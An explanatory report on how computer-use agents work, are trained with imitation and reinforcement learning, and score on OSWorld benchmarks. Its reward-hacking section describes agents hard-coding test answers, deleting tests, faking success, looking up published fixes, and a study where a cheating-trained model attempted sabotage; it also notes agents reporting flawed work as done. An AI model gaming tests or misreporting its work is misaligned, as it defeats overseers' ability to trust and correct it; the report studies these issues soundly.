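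This rule only catches failures that the harness can detect. If the first click lands in the Mileage box, the harness still reports success and types the amount there. The model can then notice the error in the final screenshot, if it looks carefully. A batch can also fill in and submit a form in a single turn, so Anthropic advises developers who want a person to approve important actions to check before each action, not only before each batch.

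Even a single click relies on an old screenshot. If a cookie notice drifts across the page at 50 pixels per second and the model takes three seconds to respond, the notice's close button will have moved 150 pixels, and the click will land on whatever is now at the old position. If the button is 24 pixels wide and the model aims at its centre, the harness would have to take the screenshot, get the model's response and click within about a quarter of a second to hit it. Taking another screenshot doesn't help, because it will also be three seconds old when the agent acts on it. The agent could compare two screenshots and aim ahead of the button, but only if it knew how long its next response would take.

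Pop-ups that move once and then stay still are easier to handle, because the next screenshot shows their new position. But the first click may hit an advertisement or a button that has moved into the old one.

References to controls fail more safely than coordinates do. When a page changes, an old reference stops working, and Playwright returns an error with an instruction to read the page again. With an old coordinate, the click still happens, even if the control is no longer there. One of OpenAI's code samples guards against this by looking up the control's current position in the page immediately before clicking, and it doesn't click if the control has moved. The harness can do this in milliseconds because the model isn't involved, but it needs access to the page's structure, which a screenshot alone doesn't provide.

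A model can also write a short program that operates the screen. OpenAI recommends this for GPT-6 Astra and keeps the ordinary list of actions as an alternative. The program can contain loops and conditions, so with one response the model might look for the close button every tenth of a second and click it wherever it is, or enter forty receipts one after another. OpenAI still tells the model to check the screen after each short group of actions.

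### How clicking compares with code

A program that enters forty receipts by clicking through a form still depends on that form. If the receipts are going into a spreadsheet instead, the agent can write to the file directly without using the screen. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), a study by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, measured how much difference this makes. Artificial Analysis set out to build a benchmark, found that the best models had already reached the top of it, and published the study on 8 December 2026.

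The study gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Each task came with a short brief and one or more files, and a program checked the saved results item by item, with partial credit. In the browser version, the agents had only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. They could not read the accessibility tree, but it would have been of limited use because these programs draw much of their interface as a graphic. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% at their highest reasoning settings.

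Artificial Analysis then gave the models the same briefs and files with no browser, only tools to run code, view an image and finish. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher than in the browser. Using code cut the cost of an attempt by about half for Terra, from $0.17 to $0.087, and by about two-thirds for Opus, from $2.90 to $0.94.

The difference in cost is more informative than the difference in scores. A model at 98% can gain at most two points, so the test could not have shown a large advantage in accuracy even if one existed. The leading models also lost most of their points on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100% and Astra 99.9% from screenshots alone.

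Most of the lost points came from misread values on the screen, and the agents usually reported the work as done anyway. Terra, Opus and three other models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misreading may explain part of the small advantage of code, since a program reads the number in a cell exactly.

Office files are also an easy case for code. Their formats are well documented, free software libraries can edit them, and the grader checked only the saved file. The result is weak evidence about programs whose data code can't access directly. Agents scored much lower on longer tasks, so the study's title does not mean that they have mastered office work in general.

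### StateAct: code first, with a specialist for the screen

*StateAct*, a Salesforce paper by Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), tested a harness built around code on longer and harder tasks. (This is a different Yang from the one who led SWE-agent.) The paper starts from the difference between a program's state, meaning the files and data it holds, and the picture it displays. A spreadsheet cell that shows 1,240 may contain that number or a formula that adds up the receipts. The two look identical, but if someone adds another receipt, only the formula gives the right total.

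Let *s* be the program's state and *f*(*s*) the screenshot it produces. Suppose two states *s*₁ and *s*₂ look the same, so that *f*(*s*₁) = *f*(*s*₂), but only *s*₁ satisfies the user's request. Then no judgement based on that screenshot alone can be right about both, however good the model's vision. Code that opens the file can tell them apart at once. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent on the screen can often do so too, by selecting the cell to show its formula or scrolling to hidden rows, though this takes more steps.

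The main agent in StateAct has a command line, Python and a file editor, but no mouse or keyboard. It first looks for where an application stores its data. If it can't find that, or if the task requires something like dragging an object across a canvas, it passes that part to a subagent that works from screenshots. Another subagent handles websites, mostly through the DOM. When the main agent reports that the task is finished, a separate checker inspects the saved result. The checker has access to the original request and the machine, but not the main agent's reasoning, and can send the work back up to three times.

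Yang and colleagues ran StateAct with Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 long desktop tasks. They also removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time:

| Set-up | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness, working from screenshots | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Command line only | 15.7% | 45.9% |
| StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
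| StateAct, with the main agent operating the screen itself | 18.5% | 51.3% |
| StateAct, without the final checker | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| StateAct, without compaction and the written plan | 21.3% | 58.7% |
| StateAct, with a weaker model for the screen | 18.5% | 43.2% |

StateAct fully completed about seven more tasks than the standard harness, which is a small difference, though its partial scores were also higher. The cost per task fell from about $72 to about $7.80. The $72 figure comes from the benchmark's creators, not from a run by Yang and colleagues, so the ninefold difference is approximate.

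A large saving is plausible because Artificial Analysis found a similar one on long tasks. In its 25 banking tasks, which allowed between 350 and 900 turns, code cost about 80% less than the browser for Terra and about 90% less for a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna. Code therefore cut costs by a factor of five to ten, compared with two to three on the short office tasks. Long jobs tend to repeat the same operation, which a program can do in one loop, while an agent on the screen may need several actions for each item. StateAct's accuracy gain was also small on shorter tasks. It completed 78.4% of OSWorld-Verified, an easier benchmark, compared with 77.3% for the standard harness.

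The command-line version did worse than using screenshots for everything, but it also lacked the subagents and the final checker, so the result doesn't show that agents need the screen. The test with a weaker screen model is cleaner. The partial score fell by 18 points, but this drop is also hard to interpret. Only 28 of the 108 tasks in the main run used the screen subagent, and they would have had to lose about 71 points each to lower the average that much. The two runs probably differed in more than click accuracy. For instance, the main agent may have called the subagent more often when its first attempts failed.

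Yang and colleagues also report that screen use accounts for 1.1% of the main agent's steps, but counting the turns inside the subagent raises the share to about 11%.

Reading the data directly did not make the agent reliable. Yang and colleagues examined the 79 tasks that StateAct did not fully complete and attributed 38 to faulty reasoning, such as a wrong value or a misread instruction. The final checker was good at spotting missing or misplaced work, and in one case found that the agent had saved only 8 of 14 calendar events. But it approved 68 of the 76 flawed results that reached it, because it usually used the same sources as the main agent and interpreted them the same way. For example, if both mistook the hotel's deposit for the full bill, the checker would approve the result.

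### When an agent still needs the screen

An agent most clearly needs the screen when a program offers no other means of access. The program may run on a remote desktop that sends only a picture, or keep its records in a database that the employee has no right to open. The old expenses site is one such program, but the agent needs the screen there only to enter the finished figures.

Some tasks depend on how the result looks. A program can confirm that a slide contains a chart with the right numbers, but it is easiest to judge from a picture whether the chart's labels overlap. Yang and colleagues expect code to have no advantage on such tasks, which include image editing and page layout. Many jobs combine visual work with work that code can do. In one successful StateAct run, the main agent wrote calendar entries directly to a file and called the screen subagent only to check how they looked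 in the calendar program.

A third reason to use the interface is that it may contain rules that exist nowhere else. Suppose an expenses form refuses any claim over £1,000 until the employee chooses a cost centre, but the database behind it accepts a claim without one. An agent that writes straight to the database would create a record that looks complete, and the finance department would reject it a week later. An agent using the form would work more slowly, but it would see the error message and ask which cost centre to use.

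When an agent can only do a monthly job through the screen, it does not have to work out the steps again each time. *PreAct* (2026) describes a method that turns an agent's first successful run into a small program, which can repeat the clicks and typing without the model reasoning through each step. The program checks that the screen looks as expected as it runs and has a fallback for when it does not, whereas a fixed script fails when somebody moves a field.

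## How are models trained to carry out tasks of many steps?

An agent filing an expense claim may have to choose a hundred actions in a row. The agent's model learns to choose them in three stages, rather than following hand-written rules. In pretraining, it learns to predict text, code and images. It then imitates recordings of people or other models doing tasks. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself, and a grader (a program, model or person) scores each attempt on whether it succeeded.

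### Pretraining and imitation

Pretraining gives the model its general knowledge, including how programs are written and what a "Submit" button does. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) is a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on its models of that name. Xiaomi pretrained the larger one, Pro, on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers, code, images and sound, including pictures of software interfaces. It then added recorded agent sessions to the training data and lengthened the context window to a million tokens.

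A model with general knowledge may still be bad at using tools. Developers teach it to use them by imitation, which they call supervised fine-tuning. The model trains on trajectories, which are full records of an agent's observations, reasoning and actions, and learns to predict each action from everything before it.

Recordings of people using computers are expensive, and they usually lack the reasoning behind each click. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, asked annotators to add their reasons afterwards and found that they could rarely reconstruct them. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), ByteDance then had people think aloud while they worked on their own computers, and software matched the transcript to the clicks. The participants included experts and novices, and the novices' recordings show how a person works out an unfamiliar program by trial and error. *OpenCUA*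 (2025) publicly released similar annotation tools, data and models.

A stronger model can also provide the recordings. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt each task four times and kept only the attempts that passed, about half of the total.

Good demonstrations contain few of the mistakes that a model trained to imitate them will make. If the demonstrator never opens the wrong menu, the model never sees how to get out of it. ByteDance dealt with this by having annotators supervise its model's live attempts. At each step the model proposed actions, and the annotator accepted one or substituted a better one, so the recordings covered situations the model got into. *EvoCUA* (2026), which describes an open model that completed 56.7% of OSWorld's desktop tasks, partly attributes the remaining gap to the best commercial systems to learning from stored recordings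 alone.

### Learning from graded attempts

In reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the actions in the better ones more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. If attempt i receives the reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) ÷ standard deviation

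where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model tries eight times to fix the comma bug in the expenses program, and two attempts pass. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of what the model wrote in the two passing attempts and lowers it for the six failing ones, in proportion to their advantages.

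If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to learn from. Xiaomi discards such groups, though it has already spent computing time on the attempts. Developers therefore need tasks that match the model's ability. A model that passes 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of passing at least once in eight attempts. At a 25% pass rate, the group has a 90% chance of containing both passes and failures. Imitation comes first partly because it can raise the pass rate enough for reinforcement learning to start.

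Wang and colleagues' main formula divides by the standard deviation, but in practice they left this step out. Their graders give partial scores. If seven attempts score 0.50 and one scores 0.52, the full formula gives the higher-scoring attempt an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give a single pass among seven failures. Subtracting only the mean gives 0.0175 for the 0.52 attempt and 0.875 for the single pass, which reflects the size of the differences in score much better.

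ByteDance used an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), instead of the group method. PPO trains a second model to predict, from each point in an attempt, how well the attempt will turn out. In a preliminary comparison, PPO produced higher and steadier rewards than the group method.

### Which of two hundred steps deserves the credit?

If the agent reads forty receipts correctly but then presses "Save draft" instead of "Submit" at step 180 of 200, the attempt fails, and with the numbers above every step gets −0.58, including the 179 before the mistake. In a successful attempt, every step gets +1.73, including pointless detours. These scoring errors partly cancel over many attempts, because useful steps appear more often in successful ones, but long attempts take a lot of computation to produce.

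*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of this problem, calls credit assignment the core bottleneck and notes that an agent's attempt can take more than a hundred turns. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) identifies another flaw in the group method. The group's mean reflects the chance of success at the start, but that chance changes during the attempt. For example, an agent that deletes the receipts at step 20 has almost no chance of success left, however sensibly it behaves afterwards.

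Researchers have proposed ways to score individual steps as well as whole attempts. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole attempt with comparisons of single steps, and weights the two according to how improbable the model's output was at each step. This method did better than those it was compared with, but only with small models in two simulated environments. Xiaomi uses a simpler rule for obvious errors such as malformed tool calls, which get no credit in a successful attempt and an extra penalty in a failed one. The rule doesn't detect mistakes in well-formed actions, such as a click on the wrong button.

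Agents can learn useful habits even from a crude score. Wang and colleagues' agent began by taking about one action per turn and learned to take between 1.4 and 1.9, which made its attempts 33–45% shorter. The researchers attribute this to the limit on turns, because attempts that reached the limit tended to score worse. The agent mostly combined predictable actions, such as typing text and pressing a key, and 98% of its right-clicks were the only action in their turn. Recovering from errors seems harder to learn. In *OpenForgeRL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained smaller open models with at most 900 reinforcement-learning tasks for each type of agent. The models got better at checking their work and finishing plans, but remained weak at recovering from errors.

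### How developers make practice tasks

A practice task needs an instruction, a starting state that the developer can restore, and a grader. For coding, public repositories provide all three. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that developers take a bug that somebody has already fixed, reset the repository to its state before the fix, and give the agent the bug's description. The grader then runs hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. *SWE-MILE* (2026) traces the growth of these collections from SWE-Gym, which used real bug reports, to SWE-smith, which inserted bugs into working code to create tens of thousands of tasks, and DeNovoSWE, which requires the agent to write a whole repository from a written specification.

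Desktop tasks follow a similar pattern. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes each task in OSWorld as having an instruction, a saved copy of a virtual machine, and a script that inspects the machine at the end. For the expenses job, the script might open the saved spreadsheet and check the total, but it would not detect that the agent had deleted and rebuilt the spreadsheet. *OSReward* (2026) points out that somebody has to write a script for every task, and that many real tasks have no outcome a script can check.

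Live websites are poor places to train agents because they require logins, limit visits and can't be reset. Practice on them could also send a finance department thousands of fake claims. ByteDance nevertheless generated tasks from 690 real websites, excluding those that needed a login, and had a model judge the results, though such models make mistakes. Wang and colleagues instead had coding agents build copies of websites.

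Sharing environments is also getting easier. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts more than 30,000 checkable tasks behind one interface and reproduces OSWorld's desktop in cheaper sandboxes that need no virtual machine.

### An open computer-use system: CUA-Gym

Researchers at the University of Hong Kong, other universities and Alibaba's Qwen team built CUA-Gym. Several of them also worked on OpenCUA. CUA-Gym has 94 imitation web applications, including mail, project management and tax filing, and 16 desktop programs. Each web application can load any starting data, so the same mail program can open with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another. Each can also report exactly what has changed since the data was loaded.

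Two AI agents build each task. One sets up the starting state and a finished example, and the other writes the grader from the task description, without access to the first agent's scripts. Wang and colleagues separated the jobs because an agent that does both tends to write a grader that checks the steps it took to build the task instead of the result the user wanted. The grader must give the starting state 0 and the finished example 1, and the agents have up to five rounds to meet this requirement. Wang and colleagues then used a panel of models and trial runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 to remove about 4,400 more tasks, leaving 32,112.

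The researchers trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained the models to imitate 3,578 successful Claude trajectories and used 10,858 tasks for reinforcement learning, in groups of 16 attempts at the same task. Each run took about five days, on 192 Nvidia H200 chips for the smaller model and 512 for the larger.

| | OSWorld-Verified, before → after | WebArena, before → after |
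|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 54.5% → 62.1% | 40.8% → 44.5% |
| Larger model | 62.2% → 72.6% | 54.0% → 56.0% |

The smaller model scored about 53% on OSWorld-Verified after imitation training, slightly below its starting score, so its whole gain on that benchmark came from reinforcement learning. Among training sets of 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, the largest gave the best results, and its scores were still rising. Each of the largest runs was done only once, so some of the differences could be luck.

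The smaller gains on WebArena, whose websites the models had not trained on, suggest that part of the improvement is specific to the training environments. Other open models have shown a much bigger gap between tests. *OpenComputer* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter EvoCUA model that scored 46.1% on OSWorld completed only 10.9% of a new set of desktop tasks. The new tasks are hard, but GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of them. Whether a developer has trained on the test itself also matters. AGI, Inc.'s *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025) reports 76.26% on OSWorld for an agent whose training included OSWorld tasks.

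### An open coding system: MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi's models are much larger. Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters and Flash has 310 billion. Coding made up 68% of their reinforcement-learning tasks. Xiaomi collected the coding tasks from sources including GitHub pull requests, its own employees' requests and existing code. When a pull request didn't describe the bug adequately, a model wrote a description from the fix, under instructions not to reveal the solution.

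Training with bad tests would teach a model the wrong behavior, so Xiaomi checked the tests. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and a second agent compared the results with the task description. The tests were probably too loose if a patch passed but looked wrong, and probably too strict if a patch failed but looked right. If a task had a reference fix, its tests also had to give the same results in eight reruns.

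Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts in all. An attempt averaged between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Xiaomi's published timeline covers 30 steps, or about 750,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. For Pro, producing the attempts accounted for 44% of the computing cost, updating the model for another 44%, and grading the attempts for the rest. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, Pro's score rose from 58.4% to 72.6% and Flash's from 48.7% to 65.7%.

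Xiaomi trained the models in several small harnesses of its own, so they would not depend on the quirks of any one harness. In a test of this approach, the average DeepSWE score rose from about 50% to 66% in three harnesses not used in training, including Codex and Claude Code.

Few outsiders can afford to repeat this, so Xiaomi released a smaller version: a 9-billion-parameter model, about 7,000 tasks and the training software. The model is a Qwen model that imitated MiMo's trajectories:

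| Test | Original Qwen model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.0% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 27.0% | 37.1% | 52.8% |
| Xiaomi's own coding test | 19.5% | 51.6% | 59.9% |

The last row makes the method look better than it is, because Xiaomi's test contains the same kinds of task as its training set. On SWE-bench Verified, imitation added only about one point. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes another open training recipe, which raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on that benchmark to 61.4%.

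### What the leading laboratories disclose

The leading American laboratories publish much less. OpenAI described its Computer-Using Agent as combining GPT-4o's vision with reasoning improved through reinforcement learning, but the announcement gives no figures for training data, environments or computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to have published nothing as detailed as Xiaomi's report about their current models. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of these companies' lead comes from better pretraining and how much from more practice tasks or better graders.

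Safety research reveals some information about how models are trained. Hubinger and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic and the safety research organisation Redwood Research trained a model on some of the coding environments that Anthropic uses for its products, and the model learned to cheat in them.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. If the only hidden test for the comma bug is the hotel bill, an agent can add a line that returns 1240 whenever the text is "£1,240.00". The test passes, but every other large receipt is still wrong, and training reinforces the trick as it would a real repair. Agents have also deleted tests or made a program exit early and report success.

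Xiaomi documented a less obvious case. It gave MiMo an old version of pytest, the testing tool in the expenses example, and asked it to fix a fault that affected Windows users. MiMo installed a newer release to check for a fix and found one in the source code. In another task, it looked up the history of a bug in Django, a web framework, to find the original solution. A programmer might reasonably do the same at work, but in training the model earns full reward for finding an answer online and gets no practice at working out a repair when none has been published.

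In Hubinger and colleagues' experiment, a model that had learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious actors and attempted sabotage when it worked in Claude Code, including in the code for the research paper. The researchers had taught it about cheating strategies beforehand, so the result shows that learning to cheat can lead to worse behaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

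Developers try to remove opportunities to cheat. Xiaomi deleted later versions of the code from each repository's history, removed leftover files that might contain the fix, and blocked network access to published solutions. It used a "hack agent" to look for remaining leaks, and repeated the cleaning until the agent found none. During training, graders gave zero to any attempt they confirmed as cheating. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts, but that could still mean up to 500 per training step, and it excludes any the graders missed. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) warns that cleaning beforehand is not enough, because models discover new shortcuts as they improve. It recommends watching for suspicious patterns during training and penalising the parts of an attempt that match them.

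Telling a model not to cheat only partly works. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, and 20.0% of the time when the prompt told it not to. Impossible problems may lead to worse cheating than other problems do. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck.

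Training can teach a model bad habits that are hard to call cheating. When Xiaomi rewarded Flash only for passing tests, the model increasingly wrote code that hid errors, relaxed checks on its input or added branches for situations that might never arise. Xiaomi then had a grader compare all the attempts at a task and give more credit to the better attempts among those that passed. Models trained this way tended to write smaller patches that stuck to the request and were easier to maintain.

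## How well do agents operate desktop and web software in tests?

The best single model completes 86% of desktop tasks that take a person a couple of minutes, a higher share than people completed on an earlier version of the same test. On office jobs that take a skilled person an hour or two, the best published results are a little over 40%. The two tests work in much the same way, but an agent has to do far more for a task to count as done in the test with longer jobs.

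### How a desktop test works

Anthropic and OpenAI both reported results on the OSWorld benchmark when they launched their first computer-use agents. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks that use real desktop programs and websites. For each task, the test program starts a virtual machine and sets it up from that task's configuration file, for example by copying in documents and opening programs. The agent then receives an instruction and works until it reports that it has finished or reaches a step limit. The test program then fetches the relevant files or settings from the machine, and a script specific to that task checks them.

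The script doesn't check how the agent reached the result. If the task is to total some receipts in a spreadsheet, an agent would pass even if it wrote the numbers in with code or repeatedly opened the wrong menu.

Even a task's starting state can be wrong. In one OSWorld task, the agent must copy a screenshot to the cursor's position in a document. The configuration file opens the document and sends eight down-arrow key presses to move the cursor to the ninth line. If the word processor is still loading, the key presses do nothing, and the agent starts with the cursor in the wrong place.

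### From 12% to 86% on OSWorld

People completed 72.36% of the original tasks, and the best early model completed 12.24%. The early models had trouble locating where to click and had limited knowledge of the programs. OpenAI's agent reached 38.1% in January 2025, but the test was becoming less useful.

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes faults in the benchmark, which the lab maintains at the University of Hong Kong. Users reported about 300 faults, even though the lab had spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before release. Some tasks relied on live websites that had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors. Some instructions were ambiguous. For example, one task was to join two data files, but the instructions didn't specify what to do with the header rows, so there were several right answers. Some scripts rejected good work. Some developers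 had also altered tasks in their own copies of the test to get higher scores.

About ten people spent two months on repairs. They mostly rewrote the scripts and left the instructions alone, to keep new scores comparable with old ones, and released the result as OSWorld-Verified on 28 July 2025. They also offered to run other developers' agents on the lab's own platform. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, shows how quickly the scores then rose:

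| Date | Best officially verified single model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B, a small specialised model | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

An agent from the company Intelligence Indeed, which can also write code, reached 90.2% in July 2026.

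Most of these figures come from a single run. Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 5, which scored 83.4%, is only nine or ten tasks and could be luck. The comparison with people is also inexact, because people scored 72.36% on the original tasks, before the repairs. Scores also depend on the step limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100.

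Checking only the final state of a task reveals little about why an agent failed. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%. The subgoal results can show whether an agent tends to make mistakes when typing or when clicking, which need different fixes.

### OSWorld 2.0: work that takes an hour or more

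The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. In June 2026 XLANG Lab released *OSWorld 2.0*, a test of 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours (Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original OSWorld.

In one workflow, the user asks the agent to submit an expenses claim in a system called ExpenseFlow. The agent has to follow a guide to the company's rules, pick the right amounts out of messy receipts, and match them with emails and bank records. It also needs employee details that appear only in an earlier report. While it is working, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can clear up, so the agent has to ask before it submits.

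To make such tasks repeatable, the researchers built 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, whose content they control. In ten tasks, the situation changes while the agent works, such as when a message arrives. Six tasks test whether the agent stops to ask the user a question. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, plays the user and can answer only from facts the researchers supplied for that task.

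Two people completed each task to check that it was possible. The researchers also ran strong agents on the tasks to look for ways to score without doing the task. For example, if the task is to find the shortest walking route, a scoring script that checks only the stops would also accept a driving route.

The script checks the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. For the expenses claim, these might include the right total, the right account code and the right attachments. Ordinary code makes most of the checks. A language model makes those that code can't, such as whether an email suits its context. The model's answers account for 11.5% of the total score.

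### Completed tasks and partial scores

OSWorld 2.0 has two scores. Epoch AI defines binary accuracy, or binary completion, as the percentage of tasks on which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that pass. For example, an agent might fill in an expense claim correctly but attach the wrong receipt, which would get the claim rejected. If it passes 26 of 27 checkpoints, its partial score for the task is about 96%, but the task counts as a failure in binary accuracy.

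Yuan and colleagues gave each agent up to 500 steps per task. Dividing the cost of an attempt by the completion rate gives the cost of each completed task:

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | $196 |
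| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |

The first three models could send several actions at once, and the other two sent one at a time. MiniMax M3's cost was low, but it completed only about five tasks. These costs exclude the time someone would need to check which tasks the agent had completed.

The completion score is lower than the partial score because a task counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes. If checkpoints passed or failed independently, an agent that passed 54.8% of them would have a 0.548²⁷ chance of completing a task with 27 checkpoints, or about one in eleven million. Opus 4.8 completed about one task in five, so its passes must be heavily concentrated in certain tasks. The tasks it completed contribute 20.6 points to its partial score. On the others it averaged (54.8 − 20.6) ÷ 79.4, or 43%. The same calculation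 for GPT-5.5 gives 42%. The two models made about equal progress on the tasks they didn't complete, but Opus 4.8 completed more tasks.

Completion rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and all of them scored zero on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks whether its limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps, so running out of steps doesn't explain its results. Yuan and colleagues blame agents losing track of constraints, missing messages and skipping checks.

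### Later results, and why they are hard to compare

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, counting partial credit. Opus 4.8's score with partial credit was 54.8%. Its lower score of 20.6% counts only fully completed tasks, so it can't be compared with Astra's 72.6%. Even the two partial scores aren't exactly comparable, because OpenAI used a revised version of the benchmark from August and only the tasks that work without internet access.

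A fairer comparison is with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7% on the same subset. Astra was also faster, taking about 40 minutes per task compared with Sol's 75, although OpenAI simulated these times.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the share of tasks Astra fully completed, but it was probably about a third, judging by other systems with partial scores of about 73%. Simular's agent Sai completed 28% of tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 33% in one of its runs, and Claude Fable 5 completed 36%. This estimate is rough because the offline subset could be easier or harder than the full set.

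Published scores for Claude Opus 5 show how much the test conditions matter:

| Source of the Opus 5 result | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, average of five runs | not given | 70.6% |
| XLANG Lab, August offline subset, as listed by OpenAI | not given | 70.2% |
| Anthropic, August version with its own changes to tasks and grading | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Snorkel AI, maximum effort, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% |
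| Snorkel AI, maximum effort, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% |

The first row comes from Steel.dev, which tracks published results and warns against mixing versions of the benchmark. The third comes from a post by the software company Vellum that reproduces Anthropic's figures. The last two come from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark. Snorkel does not explain why the model appears twice at the same setting.

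The higher entry's exact score of 44.33% is also odd, because no whole number of tasks out of 108 produces it (47 would be 43.52% and 48 would be 44.44%). It matches 43 out of 97, so the run may have left out eleven tasks. Counting those as failures would give 39.8%, close to Anthropic's own figure.

Anthropic reported 41.7% binary completion for Claude Fable 5.1 in September, with the same changes to tasks and grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists computer use among the model's largest gains. Meta reported 32.0% for Muse Spark 1.3, while Snorkel lists it at 39.3%. Neither Snorkel nor Steel.dev lists a result for the newest leading models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The best systems had roughly doubled Opus 4.8's completion rate within about three months, but test conditions differed too much to rank them.

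Costs also seem to have fallen. Simular reports that Sai cost $15.70 per task, which works out to about $56 per completed task. Simular helped develop the benchmark and ran this test of its own product.

### When the checker is wrong

Some OSWorld scoring scripts still rejected correct work after the 2025 repairs. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. (This is a different Dong from the one behind OSWorld-Pro.) Two language models reviewed every attempt, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then separately reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models disagreed.

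Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these cases, the agent had done the job but the checker rejected it. In the other seven, the task was broken, so the agent could not have passed.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Good work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
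| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

One OSWorld task required agents to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. In AssistantBench, which tests agents on the open web, one agent ran into a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated visitors. A WebArena checker marked a correct list of book recommendations as wrong.

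If an agent scores 60% on OSWorld-Verified and 17.5% of its recorded failures were actually successes, its real success rate is 67%. For a model that scores 86%, the same correction adds only about 2.5 points. But a strong agent's failures probably include a larger share of wrong verdicts, because it makes fewer real mistakes and still fails every broken task. The last few points on an old benchmark may therefore depend more on flaws in the benchmark than on the agent's ability.

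These corrections are rough. The samples are small, and the four reviewers' estimates of the error rate ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% on the 104 attempts they all judged. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, but checkers may also pass bad work, which would make scores too high.

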